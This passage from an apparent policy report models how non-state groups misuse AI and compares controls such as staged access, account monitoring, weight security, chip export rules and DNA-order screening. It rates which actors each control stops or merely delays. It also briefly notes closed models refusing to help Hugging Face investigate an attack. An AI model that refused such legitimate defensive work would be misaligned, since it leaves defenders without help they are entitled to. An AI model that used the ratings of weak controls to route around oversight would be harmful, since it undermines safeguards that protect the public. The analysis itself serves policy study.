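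The number of attempted attacks and their severity can change which type of group matters more. Suppose that in one year twenty cells each plan an attack that would injure 10 people, and one organisation plans a campaign that would injure 200. The model adds about 18 expected injuries from the cells (20 × 0.089 × 10) and about 11 from the organisation (1 × 0.054 × 200). The organisation is by far the most dangerous single group, but the cells add more expected harm in total because there are twenty of them.

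The model might also encourage more cells to try. If the number rose from twenty to twenty-four, with the same chance of success, the expected injuries the model adds through cells would rise from about 18 to about 30. Neither GAO's tests nor Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark provides evidence about this effect, because both start with someone who has already decided to ask.

### Where the simple multiplication breaks down

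The 7% and 54% figures depend on assumptions that real groups often won't meet.

A cell's chance of keeping a capability depends partly on whether failures are linked. Suppose a cell needs its account, its laptop and its one skilled member, and each has a 93% chance of lasting the month. If they fail independently, the cell has about an 80% chance of keeping all three for a month (0.93^3) and about a 7% chance of keeping them for a year. If the only danger is a police raid that would take all three at once, the chance for a year rises to 42% (0.93^12), because there is one way to fail instead of three. With spare accounts, links make failure more likely, since spares add little security if the provider can find one through another.

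The cell may make fewer mistakes with practice. If its 20% monthly risk of loss falls by a fifth each month as a result, its chance of lasting the year rises from 7% to 37%. Defenders learn too, which could push the risk back up. Members also keep some of what they have learned after they lose the model. If the benefit grows with each month of access instead of depending on a full year, the cell's expected gain from the campaign rises from 0.7 points to 3.1, and the organisation's rises from 5.4 to 7.3.

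Replacement makes the largest difference. The simple calculation treats the first loss as final, but many groups can open another account or buy another machine. If a group loses its capability with probability d each month, and has a probability r of restoring it in any month when it is missing, the share of time that the capability works settles at

share of time working = r / (r + d)

With d at 20% and r at 50%, the cell's capability would be working about 71% of the time, compared with about 91% for the organisation, whose d is 5%. The nearly eightfold difference between them almost disappears. For a long campaign, an assessor therefore learns more from finding out whether a group can replace what it loses than from estimating precisely how often it loses it.

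## Controls on access and inputs, and how long they hold

Controls that keep an AI capability expensive can weaken even if nobody relaxes them, because the capability itself gets cheaper. Sytsma (2026) sets out a simple economic framework for this problem in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, published by RAND. In this framework, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors have a reason to acquire it. A government will tolerate some of them having it but must stop the rest from acquiring it, and its controls are at risk of failing when this takes more effort than it can sustain.

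Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Falling costs alone therefore don't guarantee failure. Export controls and cloud access rules raise the cost of acquiring a capability, which matters most to actors for whom it is barely worth the price. A small increase probably won't deter a gang that expects to earn millions from it.

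### How much time a higher cost buys

A rough calculation, which is not part of Sytsma's framework, shows how long such a control might hold. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of g each year, and a control multiplies the cost by m, then

delay in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

| The control multiplies the cost by | Delay if costs fall 3x a year | Delay if costs fall 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
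| 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years |

Each further doubling of the cost adds only another four to eight months of delay, so a government would have to keep tightening a control to keep a capability out of reach. Nobody has measured how much any real control multiplies the cost. The formula describes groups that pay to develop a capability, while a group that waits for a free open-weight model is delayed only if the control slows the company that publishes it.

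Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Suppose five groups want a capability today, the number triples every year, and the authorities can watch 100 groups. The authorities would run out of capacity after about 2.7 years. If automation let them watch 1,000 groups for the same money, they would have about 4.8 years. Anthropic's staff found the data extortionist of 2025 through a one-off search, then began to build an automatic detector that could check many more accounts at little extra cost.

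The framework assumes that actors weigh value against cost, but real groups may not know the value. Boko Haram's commanders reportedly learned from foreign trainers what chatbots could do for them. Demand can therefore jump when groups learn what a tool can do, even if the cost hasn't changed.

### Seven controls compared

The table gives a rough judgement of whom each control affects. "Stops" means the actor probably can't get around the control with its own resources.

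| Control | Whom it stops | Whom it only delays | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged or verified access | Individuals and cells with no contact at an approved organisation | Groups that can wait for a similar open-weight model | Months of use, especially at small firms and abroad |
| Account monitoring | Careless users who can't replace an account | Groups with a supply of new accounts | Privacy, and some harmless requests that the filters block |
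| Weight security | Most non-state thieves, at RAND's level 3 | The most capable states | Very little, though developers' staff work less freely |
| Chip export controls | Almost no non-state group directly | Developers in restricted countries, and anyone waiting for their open models | Time and money spent on licences |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Groups that need a large cluster and can't disguise themselves | Groups with a convincing front company | Privacy, and higher compliance costs |
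| Duties on hosts of open models | People who rely on one well-known host | Anyone who can find another copy or host | Easy sharing of models, including modified ones for research |
| Limits on physical materials | Individuals and cells without a supplier | Organisations with front companies, territory or a sponsor | Convenience for laboratories, farms and businesses |

### Access to the strongest models

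In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 40 large firms, which gave them time to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* analyses this kind of head start with an economic model of a bank and an attacker. The attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has not found and repaired. A head start lets the bank repair flaws before an attack begins, and the bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works in that time.

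Full liability isn't always best in this model. An attacker who expects the bank to make repairs will hurry, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. Full liability becomes best if the head start is long enough and the bank has few flaws initially. But a long head start also makes everyone else wait for a useful AI model, which can favour a shorter head start with partial liability. More broadly, early access does little for a defender who has no reason, or no staff, to use it. Many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software lack the staff.

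The US government used a much blunter form of access control in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, because someone might have found a way past their cyber safeguards (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

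The order was an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter two weeks later exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned around the end of June with extra safeguards, but in July only approved American institutions could use Mythos. The order therefore kept Mythos from criminals who had no access through an approved institution, but also from hospitals, banks and researchers around the world. Nobody has reported that it stopped a particular attack.

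Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order also locked most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This is an overstatement, because some of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom US export law doesn't treat as foreign. They also present Z.ai's release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the order. Z.ai couldn't have trained the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

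War on the Rocks argues that the government had to use emergency export controls because it had no standard way to assess a model's security risks. It proposes a permanent review agency with legal powers designed for such emergencies. A predictable process would help ordinary users plan, but the agency would still have to act before a dangerous capability spread.

### Monitoring accounts

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* favours controls at cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools over an emphasis on chips. The centre publishes Truth on the Market, so the two sources aren't independent. Their argument fits the criminal cases, most of which came to light through providers' own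 records.

How well a ban works depends on how soon the user can return. In the earlier example, a cell with a 20% chance each month of losing its capability, and a 50% chance each month of restoring it once lost, could use it about 71% of the time. If the provider caught the cell twice as often, this would fall to 56%. Halving the cell's chance of getting back in would have the same effect, and doing both would reduce it to 38%. Providers can therefore gain as much from checking who opens an account as from watching what existing customers do.

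Identity checks are hard to do well, even on large companies with obvious warning signs. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used AI services from OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely links to the Chinese military. The list restricts only what the Pentagon can buy, so selling to the subsidiaries wasn't necessarily illegal. But if a provider doesn't turn away a subsidiary of a famous company on a public list, it will have much more trouble recognising an unknown front company.

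Stricter monitoring also has drawbacks for legitimate users. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) points out that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade its beneficial ones. A request to find the flaw in a program looks the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or exploit it. Verified accounts for security professionals reduce this problem, but they favour people whose employers can vouch for them.

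### Protecting the weights

Weight security burdens ordinary users less than any other control, since they never handle the weights of a private model. It also protects every other restriction on that model, because a thief with a copy can ignore account checks and bans. But it can't delay a group that is waiting for another developer to publish an equally good model.

The United States briefly had a dedicated export control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted any model whose weights were already public. It also exempted private models trained with less compute than the public model that used the most. Each open-weight release that used more compute than earlier ones would therefore have exempted more private models, without any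 change to the rule.

The fixed threshold would also have covered fewer dangerous models over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, well under the threshold.

The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the replacement removed the control on weights. No standing American export rule now lists model weights as a controlled item, but the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

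Other laws deal with security more indirectly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines also treat a serious security breach of such a model as a reportable incident. None of these rules sets a security level as specific as RAND's, so a company could comply and still be vulnerable to a capable criminal gang.

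### Chips and rented computing

The main new American control on computing is the rule that the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other places under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

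BIS measures the amount in "total processing performance", which is based on a chip's maximum speed and the precision of its calculations. The limit is 12 million. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a data centre would exceed it with 758 H100 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

A non-state group would almost never reach that limit. The eight-chip server that can run a compressed trillion-parameter model is about 1% of it, and the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 are about 8%. Renting 758 chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $2.2 million a month, which could use up the budget of a Conti-sized ransomware campaign within a few months.

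The list of countries also matches non-state threats poorly. It includes Cambodia, where some of the scam networks operate, but not Nigeria, where Boko Haram is active. The rule also does not cover computing that foreign companies rent inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

The rule is meant to restrain rival states and their companies, so this doesn't mean it has failed at its purpose. It could affect non-state groups indirectly by slowing the Chinese companies whose open-weight models they download. But another rule, from January 2026, had set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for China itself. One condition, in the Federal Register text, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that American customers receive. The two rules' combined effect on Chinese developers is therefore hard to predict.

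Chip sellers must now obtain information about how a foreign data centre screens its clients, including who owns them. If the data centre won't supply this, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition, until about 17 February 2027, for arrangements that need a licence. Sellers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although recipients with American headquarters can file monthly reports instead.

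Checks for Chinese or Russian ownership and large orders might incidentally expose a criminal front company, but they would probably miss a small cell that rents one server for a weekend. Requiring cloud companies to verify everyone who rents even one high-end server would cover more of the relevant groups, but also thousands of ordinary businesses and researchers. Groups could also avoid verification by running a smaller model on a gaming card.

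The legal authority for the November rule is uncertain, and a court could decide that BIS needed new legislation to issue it. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026. As of mid-November it hadn't become law, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

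Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on training compute, restrictions on how people use hosted models, and identity checks in the cloud, because evading all three takes more resources than evading one. It warns that countries acting alone would leave gaps between their rules. Non-state groups can also avoid all three controls by downloading a small model and running it at home.

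### Companies that host open models

Users get access to a published model through two kinds of company. Some, such as Hugging Face, offer the files for download, and others run the model on their own servers and sell the output. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once they publish weights.

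Most small groups can't run a trillion-parameter model themselves, so the companies that host these models seem a reasonable place to control access. A host can watch for abuse and close accounts, but the customer can then use the same model through a competitor. If one country required all its large hosts to police abuse, determined customers would go abroad, and the rule would mostly stop people who don't know where else to look.

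Download sites have less influence. A site could remove versions of a model that lack safeguards, which might stop beginners who can't modify a model themselves. But modified versions of popular models appear within days, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it somewhere else. Removal would also affect people who use these versions for legitimate work.

Requiring sites to identify everyone who downloads a model would be a much larger change. In an article against blanket export bans, Just Security objects that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful and do little about domestic misuse. Both objections seem right for small models. Relatively few people have the hardware to run the very largest models, so checks on those would inconvenience fewer people, but one leaked copy would still defeat the checks.

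China has the strictest rules of the major AI powers on releasing models to the public. A company must pass a security assessment and file its large model with the authorities before offering it as a service to the public. Companies had completed this process for more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The filing system hasn't prevented Chinese companies from publishing the most capable open-weight models, so foreign governments can't rely on it to keep those models from militias.

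### Physical materials and other inputs

Sytsma expects that controlling the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm will matter more in the long run than controlling the models. These inputs are specific to each kind of harm and may still be scarce when the models no longer are.

Some controls on explosive ingredients are much older than modern AI. Under a 2019 EU regulation, members of the public can't buy certain chemicals without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A chatbot can't get around these rules for its user. The rules burden gardeners, hobbyists and small businesses, but that burden doesn't grow as AI models improve.

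Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the requested sequence. Many large suppliers do so voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Voluntary checks stop a careless buyer but only delay one who keeps looking for a supplier outside the group. If every country with such companies required these checks, that buyer would have fewer suppliers to turn to, but laboratories would face some extra paperwork and delay.

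These controls work best against individuals and small cells. Other groups have ways around them. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies, Boko Haram captures weapons from the army, and a state can give a proxy almost anything. Restricting materials raises these groups' costs and gives police and intelligence agencies more chances to notice them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

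Fraud and hacking require no restricted materials. Fraudsters do need phone numbers, social media profiles and bank accounts to receive the money, and banks and other companies already have reasons to police these. Hackers need unfixed security flaws, so the equivalent control is fixing those flaws faster.

### Denial or preparation

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, much as governments try to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them. They proposed tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building strong safeguards into models. They reasoned that rival states could cooperate on this because none wants terrorists to have such capabilities.

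Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued the same year that denial would require increasingly intrusive controls as capabilities became cheaper. She prefers to build defences during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Her approach also depends on some delay, so the two sides disagree less about the next six months than about what happens afterwards.

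Denying access to a capability works for as long as every developer that has it keeps its weights private. For cyber capabilities in 2026, this lasted about half a year, judging by how far Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Better security at Anthropic couldn't have lengthened this period unless Z.ai had depended on stolen weights, and nobody has reported that it did. The delay would have been longer only if Z.ai had progressed more slowly or not published its weights.

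Comparisons with nuclear weapons are also less helpful when a group doesn't need the best technology. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that controls centred on computing overlook the systems most likely to become weapons, because an attacker needs only "sufficient" capability. The paper is about rival armed forces, but its argument applies even more to militias and fraudsters, who can often use a small model.

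Critics of export controls say that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite them. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that three years of restrictions didn't open a durable gap, and that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% among its top models. The traffic figures measure popularity rather than capability, and users may choose a model because it is cheap.

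The evidence on capability is mixed. Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones shrank on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests but grew slightly on Epoch AI's general index. Neither measure compares Chinese models with American ones directly, although the best open models have mostly been Chinese. The trends also don't show what would have happened without the controls. If Chinese developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, the lag might have been even shorter.

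Distillation makes the controls even harder to judge. An article in Just Security on the aftermath of DeepSeek's R1 model argues that China's apparent efficiency gains came partly from engineering and partly from capabilities its companies extracted from American models. Nobody has measured how much this extraction contributed, but if it contributed a lot, then a narrowing gap is partly a failure of account monitoring, and the chip controls might have been working.

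American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the export controls America and its allies maintained during the Cold War delayed their adversaries in acquiring technology but didn't stop them. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time and don't mistake the controls for a permanent barrier.

Defenders of open models argue that restricting access hurts the people who need protection. Truth on the Market calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* finds preliminary evidence that open models could give the US military more suppliers, better cybersecurity and systems that are easier to sustain. An incident in July 2026 supports their argument: Hugging Face needed open-weight models to investigate an attack when closed ones refused. But open publication gives attackers and defenders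 a model on the same day. A defender who needs two months to install fixes would be better off if approved users got the model before everyone else.

Such a head start can be too short. Seven months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If those fixes all came in the seven months, that is about 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take about four more years. The rate may well improve, and some flaws matter much less than others. But the head start in cyber was about six months, so Toner's approach would need far more people and money for repairs, especially at projects that volunteers run.

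The timing is worse in biology. At release, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's closed frontier model on practical laboratory questions, so by that measure defenders had almost no head start. New vaccines, air filtration in public buildings and early outbreak detection systems can take years to put in place. However, AI made little measurable difference to how many novices completed the main tasks in the Massachusetts laboratory trial. Defenders' extra time comes mostly from the difficulty of the physical work, and compulsory checks on DNA orders could add more time however long models stay private.
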